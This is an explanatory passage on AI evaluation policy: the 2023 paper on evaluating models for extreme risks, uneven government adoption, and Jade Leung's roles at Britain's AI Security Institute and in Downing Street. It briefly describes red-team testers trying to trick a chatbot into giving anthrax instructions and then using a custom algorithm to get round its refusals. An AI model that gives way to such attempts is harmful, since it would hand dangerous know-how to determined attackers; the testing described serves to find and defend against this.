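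*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors including Leung and Dafoe, is about how to tell whether a model is dangerous. The authors distinguish two kinds of test. Dangerous capability evaluations measure whether a model could do serious harm if someone directed it to, for example by carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people, while alignment evaluations measure whether it is inclined to use its abilities for harm. Developers need both because a model might be able to write an effective cyberattack but reliably refuse to do so.

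The paper describes a scheme in which developers test models during training and before release, and give outside researchers and auditors access. The results inform decisions about whether to continue training, how widely to release the model and how carefully to guard it against theft. The paper warns that tests can miss dangers nobody thought to look for, and that a good result can create false confidence. These problems limit what a regulator can conclude when a model passes.

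By late 2026 governments had adopted these ideas unevenly. President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report on their largest training runs until it was revoked. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. California requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state. Licensing has made the least progress. The closest equivalent, the short-lived export licence requirement for Anthropic's models, was based on trade law and had little in common with the public standards that the 2023 paper proposed. Testing has spread furthest, partly because governments can do it without new legislation.

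### Testing models for the British government

According to TIME's 2024 profile of her, Leung left OpenAI in October 2023 and took a large pay cut to become Chief Technology Officer of the new AI Safety Institute. She told the magazine that decisions about how to govern AI should belong to a "public interest body that is genuinely representing people". Her emphasis was different in 2018, when she suggested that one might trade some democracy for speed. But she was discussing who should start the process, and even then she wanted public accountability. It is unclear from her remark to TIME whether she would still want companies to go first.

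The AI Security Institute says it tests leading models before their public release, advises officials in Britain and allied countries, and has put more than £15 million into research grants. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report, describes one such test in May 2026. Four experts tried to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused their direct requests, they turned to a custom algorithm. Testers do this to find out whether a model's safeguards would hold against someone determined to get round them.

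In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that its scientists were not there to examine freedom of speech or to decide what counts as bias. He listed their subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control. The government made this decision about its own institute, and it is not evidence of Leung's priorities.

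The institute bears on Leung's 2018 claim that governments lack technical expertise. The British government hired people from OpenAI and Google, and designed the institute to work like a start-up. A state can therefore gain the expertise to study advanced AI within a few years if it recruits from the companies that have it. Access to models is harder to gain, because the institute is not a regulator and still depends on developers' agreement to test models before release. Leung's view that companies hold the best information about their own models remains largely correct.

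Cooperation with a few large companies also covers less of the problem than it used to. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, perform about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If a test finds a danger in an open model after release, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

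In August 2025 Leung also became the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She replaced Matt Clifford and divided her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Markson's *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (2025). She reported to Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and to Kyle. Her role was to help the country benefit from AI as well as prepare for its effects, according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. The work included promoting the industry. When she left the post, the AI minister credited her with an AI agreement with Ukraine and with establishing AI Growth Zones across the country.

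Leung no longer holds either full-time job. The Cabinet Office announced on 23 September 2026 that she would step back from both at the end of the month and take up her present role in the institute's leadership. She also became a part-time visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The announcement quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the AI minister, but not Leung. She now advises the AI Taskforce on security. Burnham's government created the taskforce in July 2026, under Lord Vallance, to put AI "at the very centre of government", according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026).

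Britain has not settled whether testing by agreement is enough. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as on a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The institute connects Britain to American and Chinese developments in AI, and companies might share less with it if it could also penalise them. An institute without such powers can find and report a danger, but it must rely on the developer or the government to act.
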